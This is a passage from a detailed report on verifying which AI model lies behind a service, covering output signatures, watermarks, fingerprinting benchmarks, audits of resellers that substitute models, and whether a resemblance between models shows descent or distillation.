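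Signatures were much more reliable, where they existed. Under a standard called C2PA, a company can attach a signed statement to a media file naming the model that produced it. Files from 18 of the 19 models carried some origin information, but only BytePlus, which sells the Seedance models, signed its clips in a way that let the researchers confirm the tier. The researchers verified all 187 clips they audited from three Seedance tiers. In a simulation, they swapped tiers in 100 signed clips and caught every swap without falsely accusing an honest seller.

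Other companies' signatures were weaker evidence. Grok's clips carried valid signatures, but each came with its own self-made certificate, so a buyer couldn't confirm through a trusted authority who had signed it. The signatures also used the same product name for different tiers. Clips from ten other models carried labels under a Chinese standard, which the researchers couldn't authenticate without the companies' keys.

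Even a valid signature shows only what the company said about the original file. It doesn't show which weights or how much computing the company used, so the company could use a weaker model or less computing and still issue a valid signature. Seedance's signatures also didn't include the buyer's request or a trusted timestamp. A reseller could therefore deliver an old clip with a valid signature, and the buyer would detect this only by finding the clip's identifier in an earlier order.

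Ordinary processing can also make a signature useless. When the researchers re-encoded signed clips, or just moved the video into a new file, they could no longer verify the signatures. A missing signature therefore doesn't prove that the reseller cheated, so TokenRhythm's researchers suggest that buyers' contracts give them a right to the original file.

### Who has to cooperate

An owner can check for a planted signal as long as the stolen model still answers questions. For the mixture-of-experts watermark, the owner needs only some of the model's text. But the thief still controls the model's inputs and outputs. When Russinovich and colleagues had another model rewrite every reply, only two of their ten signals survived, just enough for a match under their rule. They admit that no signal of this kind would survive if the operator made the model always give the same reply, although few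 customers would pay for such a service.

Better disclosure relies on the company under suspicion to cooperate. An operator can turn log-probabilities off, or recognise likely audit questions and send them to the genuine model, which supplies genuine log-probabilities. Hardware attestation requires the operator to install suitable chips and let customers check the results. Signed outputs require the original company to sign and every reseller to pass the signed output on unchanged.

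Customers can insist on these things to some extent, because they can write them into a contract or buy from another provider. If most providers offered them, a provider's refusal would be suspicious. The owner of a stolen model has no contract with the thief and no other provider to turn to. If the thief discloses nothing, the owner can rely only on signals they planted before the theft and on the model's characteristic behaviour.

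## Whether the signal survives changes to the model

People who take someone else's model usually change it by fine-tuning it for a new task, quantizing it to save memory or giving it their own system prompt. Those who trust only weights argue that these ordinary changes disturb a model's answers far more than its weights, so a behavioural test will miss many derivatives. Supporters of behavioural tests reply that the older tests were poor or had a different purpose, and that newer ones miss far fewer derivatives.

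### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to compare both kinds of evidence on the same models. Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on it. The benchmark covers seven lineages, each with a base model and its descendants: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The models have between 1.1 and 14 billion parameters.

The benchmark has 149 model instances in 13 categories. Shao and colleagues count every category as a kind of modification, including two that are starting points, the base models and the instruction-tuned versions that developers have trained further to follow requests. Five categories contain models whose weights were changed by full fine-tuning, a lighter form of fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation. The other six leave the weights unchanged and cover three types of system prompt, different randomness settings, retrieved documents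 and some simple attempts at disguise.

Six base models and seven instruction-tuned models serve as sources. Pairing each of these 13 with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs, and a test has to determine whether each pair is related. Shao and colleagues ran eight methods, including a simple one of their own that compares the average embedding of each model's answers.

| Method | Evidence | AUC | Accuracy | Related pairs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
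|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread | Weights | 0.995 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Gradient fingerprint | Gradients | 0.798 | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Behaviour | 0.712 | 82.0% | 22.7% |
| Model equality testing | Behaviour | 0.654 | 89.2% | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Behaviour | 0.632 | 84.4% | 25.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | Behaviour | 0.581 | 87.9% | 28.2% |

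The accuracy column makes the behavioural tests look better than they are, because most of the pairs are unrelated. If every model in a lineage counts as related to that lineage's sources, only 279 of the 1,937 pairs are related. A test that always answered "unrelated" would detect no derivatives but would still be 86% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of TRAP or LLMmap.

Model equality testing did slightly better than that, but it still missed most of the related pairs. If it detects 35.6% of the 279 related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,658, it misses about 180 related pairs but still classifies about 99 + 1,641 = 1,740 pairs correctly, an accuracy of about 90%.

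AUC can also mislead, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, including ones too lenient to justify accusing a company of theft. For example, TRAP has a higher AUC than model equality testing but detects fewer related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

The benchmark's design also raises the weight-based scores somewhat. In 84 of the 149 instances, the suspect is an instruction-tuned model with unchanged weights, which a weight-based method can hardly fail to recognise. *SELF* (2025), which describes another weight-based method, reports a fairer test on the 65 instances with distinct weights. At a 1% false-positive rate, HuRef identified 88.8% of the related models and the new method identified 97.9%. Weight-based methods therefore still outperform behavioural tests when the easy cases are excluded.

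Nearly all the mistakes by HuRef and attention spread involved TinyLlama, and both had a perfect AUC for every other source model. HuRef, REEF and the method in *SELF* all failed to recognise one merge that contained only a very small share of TinyLlama's weights. The share is so small that it is debatable whether this merge should count as a derivative.

### Which changes do the most damage

The next table gives the AUC for several kinds of change. System prompts and retrieved documents don't alter the weights, so Shao and colleagues measured their effects only on the behavioural tests.

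| Method | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | General system prompt | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
| HuRef | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.985 | – | – |
| REEF | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.936 | – | – |
| Gradient fingerprint | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.818 | – | – |
| TRAP | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.728 | 0.697 |
| Model equality testing | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.659 | 0.699 |
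| LLMmap | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.650 | 0.696 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.585 | 0.568 |

Fine-tuning weakened the signal most, leaving three of the four behavioural tests close to chance, but it barely affected HuRef and attention spread. System prompts and retrieved documents weakened the signal less, though the highest AUC with either was only 0.762, which TRAP reached with role-playing prompts.

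TRAP also performed better when the source was an instruction-tuned model (AUC between 0.776 and 0.889) than when it was a base model (between 0.504 and 0.707). Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more predictably and so leave a clearer fingerprint.

That may be part of the reason, but the choice of suspects probably explains much of the difference. All 84 instances with untouched weights run instruction-tuned models. When the source is instruction-tuned, 91 of the 149 related suspects (61%) have exactly the same weights as the source, compared with 6 of 130 (5%) when it is a base model.

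Across the whole benchmark, 97 of the 279 related pairs, or 35%, have identical weights. A test that always recognised an identical model and guessed about everything else would have an AUC of 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67 and would catch about 35% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.654 and caught 35.6%. The overall scores don't show which pairs it caught, so the resemblance could be partly coincidence. But together with the near-chance results for fine-tuning, the similar scores suggest that the older behavioural tests mostly recognise the same model in a new setting and provide little evidence about retrained models.

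*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) largely followed LeaFBench's procedure, but with models that interpret images as well as text. It tested 154 instances built from 19 models. HuRef detected 86.3% of modified models at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 78.6% for attention spread, 34.3% for sentence embeddings and 31.9% for LLMmap. Model equality testing detected none.

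The weight-based methods had a new difficulty here, because developers often build different image-reading models on the same language model. HuRef gave Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B a similarity of 0.969, since both contain Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues treat this as a confusion between two separate models, but the score also correctly indicates shared ancestry. A defender who gets such a score therefore still has to find out which component the models share.

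### Thirty models and two commercial services

Yang and colleagues had already found similar weaknesses in TRAP and ProFLingo, the two methods that search for prompts that produce a set answer. The study's four source models were the base models LLaMA-7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The suspects were 30 open-weight models and two commercial services, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

TRAP identified only the source. Each source gave its target number between 95% and 100% of the time, but the official instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma never did, and neither did Vicuna, a fine-tuned LLaMA.

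ProFLingo did better, but its results varied between models. With Llama 2 as the source, Vicuna 1.5 gave 58% of the intended wrong answers and Orca 2 gave 38%. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 gave only 4%, fewer than the unrelated OLMo-7B-Instruct, which gave 8%. Both commercial services gave none, as expected if they are unrelated to the four sources.

Yang and colleagues think ProFLingo finds more derivatives because of its several prompt templates, whereas TRAP uses only one.

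ProFLingo judges a suspect model by comparing it with unrelated models. A defender who flagged every suspect that scored above the highest-scoring unrelated model would catch nine of the 19 derivatives in Yang and colleagues' results: six of Llama 2's ten, two of Mistral's four, one of LLaMA's two and none of Gemma's three. The defender would make no false accusations, but only because the unrelated models' highest score is the threshold. Another unrelated model might score higher, and Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has said how to choose the unrelated models.

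### Searching a thousand services

When derivatives are rare, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false accusations than true ones. If an owner tests 1,000 services and 10 of them run derivatives of the owner's model, the test would wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990 on average, and could correctly flag at most 10.

With LLMmap's scores on LeaFBench, the owner would correctly flag about 10 × 0.253 ≈ 2.5 services and wrongly flag about 990 × 0.01 ≈ 9.9. Only about one flag in five would be correct, and the owner would miss more than seven of the 10 derivatives.

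With attention spread, the owner would correctly flag 10 × 0.992 ≈ 9.9 services and wrongly flag the same number. So even with an excellent test, half the flagged services would be false positives. But the owner would have found almost every derivative and could then check the roughly 20 flagged services by another method. This comparison also assumes that the owner has the weights of all 1,000 models, which is unlikely if they are commercial services.

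The same LLMmap result means much more if the owner already has reason to suspect a particular service. If there is an even chance that the service runs a derivative, a flag raises the probability to 0.253 / (0.253 + 0.01) ≈ 96%. The absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.747 / (0.747 + 0.99) ≈ 43%. A weak behavioural test can therefore strengthen an existing suspicion but does little to clear the service.

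These calculations are optimistic in one respect, because LeaFBench's 1% false-positive rate comes from a threshold chosen using the correct answers. A real investigator has to set the threshold on known models and hope that the unrelated services resemble them.

### Newer tests on the same benchmark

Researchers have since raised the behavioural scores on LeaFBench. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests measured the wrong thing. Their method, ZeroPrint, measures how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly.

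The argument starts with a single unit of a neural network, which computes Y = f(WX + K). X is the input, W and K are learned numbers, and f is a curved function that can squash different values together. The output's sensitivity to the input is:

D = dY/dX = W × f′(WX + K)

The weight W affects Y only through f, but in D it also appears as a plain multiplier. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shao, Chen and their co-authors prove that D carries at least four times as much information about W as Y does. The proof covers one unit and uses an approximation, so it gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee the same advantage in a whole language model.

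A defender with only an API can't calculate D, so ZeroPrint estimates it:

1. Take two requests to complete a piece of code, and make four variants of each by replacing some words with similar ones.
2. Send all ten requests to the model 20 times each, which makes 200 queries.
3. Use an embedding model to turn the requests and answers into lists of numbers, averaging the repeated answers.
4. Find the matrix J that best predicts the change in the answer from the change in the request: Δy ≈ J Δx.
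5. Average the matrices for the two original requests, then correlate the result with the source model's.

ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.720, only slightly above TRAP's, but it identified 36.6% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with TRAP's 22.7%. With one answer per request instead of 20, ZeroPrint's AUC fell to 0.607. Raising the number of variants from four to 14 increased the AUC to 0.778.

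In November 2026, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, improved on this with the same budget of 200 queries. They make typing errors in the requests by swapping neighbouring letters, then record how each error shifts the model's average answer. Some of the shift is common to all the errors, so they subtract the average shift and compare what remains:

τ = (1/K) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) · (tᵢ − t̄)

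K is the number of altered requests, sᵢ and tᵢ are the source's and the suspect's shifts for request i, and s̄ and t̄ are their averages. The real shifts are long lists of numbers, which Han and colleagues rescale to the same length, but this example uses single numbers. Suppose two errors shift the source's answers by 3 and 1, and a suspect's by 2 and 0. After subtracting the averages, both models' shifts are +1 and −1, so τ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which means the suspect reacts to the errors as the source does. If another suspect's answers shift by 0 and 2, subtracting the average gives −1 and +1, so τ = −1, which means it reacts in the opposite way.

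SetPrint's AUC was 0.776, and it detected 40.3% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's shifts so that they no longer lined up with the source's, the AUC fell to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. They also tested LLM DNA with a trained classifier, which had a higher AUC (0.806) but detected only 29.2% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. SetPrint would therefore suit a defender worried about false accusations better.

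This is real progress, but SetPrint still misses about six in ten related pairs. REEF misses fewer than four in ten, and it is far from the best of the methods that require access to the weights.

### Stemma's multiple-choice questions

The best evidence that a behavioural signal survives changes to the model comes from a test that avoids free text. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) point out in *Stemma* that fine-tuning can change a model's wording without changing what it means, so they ask multiple-choice questions and compare only the chosen options.

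Most capable models choose the right answer to an easy question, so agreement on it says little about descent. Stemma looks for distinctive mistakes. It keeps a question only if the source model:

- chooses the same wrong answer in most of the possible orderings of the options
- prefers that answer to the others by a wide margin
- makes a mistake that an unrelated model rarely makes.

The defender then asks the suspect each question with the options in several orders. The score is the share of replies that match the source's choice.

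Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen2.5-7B as the source. On 40 randomly chosen questions, its instruction-tuned version matched the source's choice 32 times, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21 times. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, they matched it 39 and 10 times, respectively. With four options per question, random guessing would produce 10 matches on average.

In the main test, on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and caught 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. In a second test, on 1,260 pairs with the models run under varied conditions, it had an AUC of 0.995 and caught 93.5% of related pairs.

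These figures are close to HuRef's, and they show that a model's behavioural fingerprint can remain detectable after fine-tuning. But they come from Zhang and colleagues' own collection of models, so they can't be compared directly with the LeaFBench scores. Stemma also needs more access to the source model than ZeroPrint or SetPrint does. It uses the source model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) to choose the questions, although the suspect model need only return text. The source model's owner would have the logits, but a customer comparing two closed services usually wouldn't.

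Zhang and colleagues also assume that the operator isn't trying to defeat the test. Deliberate evasion makes behavioural evidence less reliable than any of these figures suggest.

### Exact versions and derivatives

Some methods score low on LeaFBench because they were designed for a different task. TRAP and model equality testing both check for one specific model, so treating a fine-tuned version as different is arguably correct. LeaFBench counts those results as misses because it tests whether one model descends from another. The eight methods tested didn't include Nikolić and colleagues' next-token test, which is meant for derivatives.

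Tests that name an exact version have also improved. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) addresses the problem of unknown system prompts. A medical assistant may refuse a question about code, and a long system prompt can influence an answer more than the question does. AdaptPrint therefore asks questions about the service's own subject. To compare the service with each candidate model, it puts the same questions to the candidates, has them continue the service's answers, and asks follow-up questions.

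The method relies on a model assigning higher probability to its own writing than other models do. Li and colleagues checked this by collecting 50 answers from each of four models and calculating the probability that every model assigned to each answer. The model that wrote an answer generally assigned it the highest probability.

With 27 candidates and 18 different system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in the top five 92.1% of the time. Its first-place rate was 32.5 percentage points higher than that of the method it was compared with. This result would help a customer checking for a substituted model, but it doesn't show that AdaptPrint could recognise a derivative that isn't among the candidates.

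READER can identify a model's family even when it gets the version wrong. In a test with 100 candidates, Liu and colleagues found that it named the right model 50.4% of the time from one response and 96.2% of the time from 100 responses. With 100 responses, it made 19 errors in 500 decisions, and every error confused two models from the same family. These errors would matter to a customer who paid for a particular version, but not to a model owner who only wants to know whose family of models a service is using, provided that the service's model belongs to one of the families on the list.

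## What a match or a mismatch proves about a live service

A customer who pays a reseller for GPT-5 sees the answers but not the model that produced them. Unofficial resellers have plenty of customers because OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices can be too high for students and small laboratories. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". They sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, bypass the developers' regional restrictions, and don't disclose where they send customers' requests.

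### The reseller audit

Zhang and colleagues began with the code that accompanied papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with each new address they found. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. If a service wasn't running the model it advertised, some of those papers may describe the wrong model.

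Customers have little recourse because individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. One reseller uses more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its own products as distilled, reverse-engineered or of undisclosed origin. Several other resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages.

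Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H. They tested the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each reseller, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one reseller. Their main tool was LLMmap, which finds the known model whose answers are most like the endpoint's. They extended its list of known models to 60.

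Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more (12.50%) matched the advertised model, but their answers were over 1.25 times as far from its fingerprint as the official service's answers were. The other ten passed.

The researchers also used model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The result often depended on the questions. For seven of the 24 endpoints, the test found a difference from the official service on either competition maths problems or graduate-level science questions, but not both.

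### How often the tests were wrong

Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own to check both tests. Three ran the advertised model, and three ran a different one: GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash in place of Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model in place of its reasoning model.

| Test | Accuracy | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
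| LLMmap | 96.00% | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model equality testing | 88.33% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a false-positive rate of 3%, LLMmap would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. Eleven failures would then be overwhelming evidence that something was wrong at these resellers.

But an honest reseller might add a system prompt or change the temperature, and the 3% may not hold under those conditions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five models in six configurations each, varying the system prompt, temperature and retrieved documents. LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of these 30 honest trials, and model equality testing wrongly flagged 29. At LLMmap's rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about 15 failures, more than the audit found.

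Fang and colleagues were comparing these tests with their own, and five models are too few to estimate a general rate. The false-positive rate for real resellers could be anywhere between the two estimates. Some of the alarms were correct in a sense, because a new system prompt changes the hosted configuration. A customer who wants exactly the official service would want to know about that change, but it isn't evidence that the reseller swapped the model.

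The known-answer check also didn't test what happens when a reseller uses a model that isn't on LLMmap's list of 60, because all three substitutes were on the list.

### Matches that hid poor service

A service can match a model's fingerprint and still be much less accurate than the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the model's fingerprint, but they averaged about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's official service. On a set of legal questions, the resellers' versions scored between 40 and 43 percentage points below the official service.

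Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. That may not be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek's chat model, which doesn't reason at length before answering, still got 73% of the MedQA questions right through its official API. Oddly, the three resellers also agreed with the official service at almost the same rate, with both right or both wrong on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions. A shared supplier or a common technical fault, such as cutting answers short, would explain that similarity, but the audit can't establish the cause.

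Gemini-2.5-pro at reseller A also matched its own fingerprint, with an average distance of 18.04, the same as the official service's. Model equality testing found a difference on the science questions but none on the competition maths problems. Marking the answers was the simplest way to find the fault, and it showed that the endpoint's accuracy on those same maths problems was 40 percentage points lower than the official service's.

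### Mismatches that may name the wrong model

Resellers A and E each sold an endpoint labelled GPT-5, but LLMmap matched both endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China that can run on a single graphics card. If the matches are right, customers who paid for GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, were getting GLM-4-9B instead.

The matches were poor, though. Answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service were at an average distance of 13.14 from the GPT-5 fingerprint, while the two resellers' answers were 20.88 and 23.50 from the GLM fingerprint. Some models' answers vary more than others', and the official services' distances from their own fingerprints ranged from 11.83 to 20.01. The resellers' distances therefore don't rule out GLM, but LLMmap always returns the closest model on its list, however far away it is.

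The maths scores are stronger evidence against GLM. The two endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5, which solves most of the competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about GLM's size, solved 3.33%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tests, and they show that Qwen2.5-7B nearly equals GPT-4o-mini on the science questions. But it was 11 points behind GPT-4o-mini on the maths problems, where GLM would have had to nearly match the much stronger GPT-5. The endpoints more likely ran a strong model missing from the list, or GPT-5 itself with a different prompt or settings.

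Other mismatches would make little commercial sense as fraud. In four of the 11 failures, LLMmap matched the endpoint to a more expensive model from the same developer. Reseller H, for example, charged $2.18 per million output tokens for an endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini, but LLMmap matched it to GPT-5, for which OpenAI charged $10. If H was serving GPT-5, it would have lost money on every request unless it had a very cheap source. LLMmap often confuses closely related models, so this looks more like an error by LLMmap than fraud by the reseller.

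Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is answering. Elsewhere they say that when a service sold under one name matches another model, the evidence "establishes a deceptive model claim". They define this phrase to mean that the advertised name conflicts with the fingerprint, whatever the operator intended. A reader who missed the definition would take it as an accusation of fraud, which the GPT-5 results can't support.

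### Finding a difference without naming the substitute

It's easier to show that a service differs from the official one than to name the model it runs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test with a separate step for each. The auditor repeatedly asks questions with a fixed set of possible answers and checks whether the replies fit the advertised model. If they don't, the auditor looks for the likeliest substitute among a set of candidate models. The evidence of a difference can therefore be strong even if the model actually running isn't one of the candidates.

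KBF, Fang and colleagues' method, checks a service for a substituted model without trying to identify the substitute. It uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which might include the height of an obscure mountain. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a single model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. Between these are questions to which a model consistently gives an answer, often a wrong one, that other models don't give.

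The auditor collects these answers from the official service, asks the questions again to measure how often the service's answers change, and then asks the reseller the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, changed its answer on 1.3% of 224 questions. Since this is only an estimate, KBF allows for a true rate of up to about 4.4%, and flags a reseller only if its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that. One platform's Sonnet gave different answers to 5.4% of the questions and passed, while another's gave different answers to 43.8% and failed.

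KBF detected all 155 substitutions in the main test, where the substitute was always cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 74 trials without a substitution, drawn from the main test, the 30 trials with varied configurations and a later test of newer models. Even if those trials were independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%.

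Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six commercial platforms and flagged seven, six of them Claude models. They call KBF a screening method and say that determining why the answers differed would require independent evidence.

They also compared cheap and expensive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on seven platforms. KBF flagged the cheap version on five platforms and the expensive one on one. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost. They tested only 24 endpoints and compared different models across resellers, so they could easily have missed this pattern.

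### When the true model is not on the list

A test that identifies models needs a way to reject poor matches. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built one into LIDAR, a test for coding agents. A coding agent is a model plus a "harness", the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands. The customer runs the harness on their own computer and can record everything the agent does, even if a remote service hides the model.

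LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug. One version tells it to run the tests before finishing, and the other leaves the choice to the agent.
- The agent runs some tests and fixes a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent simply retries or investigates.
- The agent follows a written specification. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the specification, and LIDAR records which of them the agent obeys.

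Wang and colleagues turn the six recordings into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tests its code after the last edit, and compare these with recordings of known models in the same harness. When the true model was always among the 24 candidates, LIDAR identified it 91.39% to 98.89% of the time, depending on the harness.

The open-set experiment registered 16 models, used four others to develop a filter for unknown models, and kept four more for the final test. LIDAR could now return one of three verdicts on a service's claim: "supports", "contradicts" or "unknown". It correctly identified and accepted registered models 71% to 76% of the time, and wrongly accepted unregistered ones 12% to 15% of the time. A different split of the data used to set up the filter lowered both rates, to 58.8% for correct acceptances and 2.5% for wrong ones.

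The four unregistered models were a small but hard sample, because each had close relatives on the list. LLMmap accepted 90% to 100% of them as known models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMmap, since LIDAR's filter had been trained on four unknown models and LLMmap's had not. In Hu and colleagues' tests of DistDNA, LLMmap's original filter did better, but it still accepted 53% of unknown models and rejected 48% of known ones. A match to GLM in the reseller audit may therefore be weak evidence that GLM was running.

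DistDNA's filter accepted about half of the unknown models at its usual setting, which is meant to accept 95% of known models. A stricter setting, meant to accept 80% of known models, accepted 18.25% of the unknown models but rejected 15.50% of the known models in the test.

Hu and colleagues warn that a false attribution can damage a company's reputation and cause it legal trouble, especially if the true model is missing from the list of candidates. Before an attribution is used in a way that has serious consequences, they want corroboration from documents or the model's weights, a calibrated estimate of the uncertainty, and a process for the accused to contest the result.

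### A perfect score that did not last

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (August 2026) shows that a test can look flawless until it is tried on new models. The study asked whether token counts could be used to determine whether two services belonged to the same named family, such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

The test sent 30 texts to two services and compared the token counts they reported. If one service adds a hidden prompt of fixed length, its counts will all be higher by the same amount. The score is therefore the share of texts with the most common difference. For example, if one service reports 10, 14, 21 and 30 tokens and the other reports 13, 17, 25 and 33, the differences are 3, 3, 4 and 3, and the score is 75%.

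On 12 development pairs, this separated related from unrelated models perfectly. The lowest related pair scored 0.789 and the highest unrelated pair 0.533. The study set the threshold at 0.725, then applied it to 12 held-back pairs.

Only six of those pairs produced enough data in all three repeats, a coverage of 50%. For the others, the services limited the number of requests, left out the token counts or refused the connection. Four of the six usable pairs were related, and the test recognised two of them, a sensitivity of 50%. It correctly classified both unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%.

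One of the missed pairs consisted of dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. This pair scored 0.433, while the same two models without fixed dates had scored 0.789 in the development set. The study could not determine whether the tokenizer, a hidden prompt or the provider's way of counting caused the difference. Without the held-back pairs, it would have reported a perfect test.

### Reporting an attribution

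An investigator should choose the threshold before testing the suspect, because a small change in the threshold can alter the result. In the reseller audit, three endpoints matched the right model but exceeded the limit of 1.25 times the official distance. With a limit of 1.2 times, five would have done so.

The test's developer should also set some models aside and test the method on them only after it is final. If the developer then improves the method after looking at its failures on those models, the new version needs to be tested on new ones.

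A test must allow "unknown" as an answer, which is different from having no data. The token-count study recorded no score when a service reported too few counts, because a score of zero would have meant that the counts disagreed. Counting missing data as disagreement would mean treating every request limit as evidence of fraud.

One test isn't enough, because results can vary even when nothing suspicious is happening. One pair of Qwen models scored anywhere from 0.667 to 1.0 on the token-count test, so a single run could have put the pair on the wrong side of the threshold. Resellers can also change suppliers or send only some requests to a cheaper model. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, two rounds of questions reliably detected partial diversion only when it affected at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into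 normal use every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers so that others can check them.

The report should then claim only what the result supports:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers match the advertised model | The test found no difference on these questions at this time | Changed settings, other tasks and later requests |
| Answers differ from the official service's | The hosted configurations probably differ | Whether the weights differ |
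| Answers are closest to another model's | That model is the best candidate on the list | Close relatives and unlisted models |
| No candidate is close enough | The true model may not be on the list | Which model is running |
| Too few usable answers | Nothing | Whether the services differ at all |

A fair report on reseller A's GPT-5 endpoint might read: "In late 2025, this endpoint's answers differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on both maths and science questions. The closest of 60 candidates was GLM-4-9B, but the match was poor and the endpoint's maths scores make that model unlikely. We don't know which model the endpoint was running." To identify the model, the customer would need the reseller's records or a signed hardware report showing which model was loaded.

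## Whether likeness shows descent or only imitation

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and people questioned its origin almost at once. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology policy office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3.

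The Insider suggested that K3's weights, which Moonshot had promised to publish, might clarify where the model came from. They could show whether K3 inherited weights from another public model, but they wouldn't settle a claim of distillation, because a model trained by distillation doesn't have to share any weights with its teacher. K3's behaviour might still carry traces of Claude's, but a model can pick up such traces without its developer querying Claude.

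### Four reasons for a resemblance

A suspect model may behave like a source model because its developer started from the source's weights, and comparing the two models' weights should then show this. If the weights don't match, the developer may have trained the suspect on the source's answers.

A developer can also end up with those answers unintentionally, because people post chatbots' replies online and developers collect web pages as training data. SOLAR-10.7B's answers identify it as GPT-3, for example, but they aren't enough to establish whether its developers queried OpenAI, downloaded somebody else's collection of answers or gathered the text from the web. The same is true of K3 when it calls itself Claude.

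The remaining possibility is that the models are alike because they were trained in similar ways. If two companies reward their models for polite, well-organised answers, the models may develop the same habits even if neither company has used the other's text.

### How alike shared data makes two models

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's distinctive style comes from its training data. They gave each model the opening characters of a million web pages to continue, then trained two classifiers to recognise which model had written a passage. One classifier used only counts of word fragments, while the other, a small language model, could also use their order and context.

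With six public models from different developers, the fragment-counting classifier was right 49.2% of the time and the language-model classifier 85.0%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens. They compared three models at a time, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Fragment counter | Language model |
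|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (the size of each training step) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (the starting weights and the order of the data) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Every score is above chance, so even a different random seed leaves a trace, which Suzuki and colleagues call a natural fingerprint. This fingerprint helps to tell models apart but is less useful for tracing descent, because most scores are only a little above chance. The models in the last row started from different random weights and inherited nothing from one another, yet the better classifier could barely distinguish them. Models like these became even harder to tell apart as training continued to a trillion tokens.

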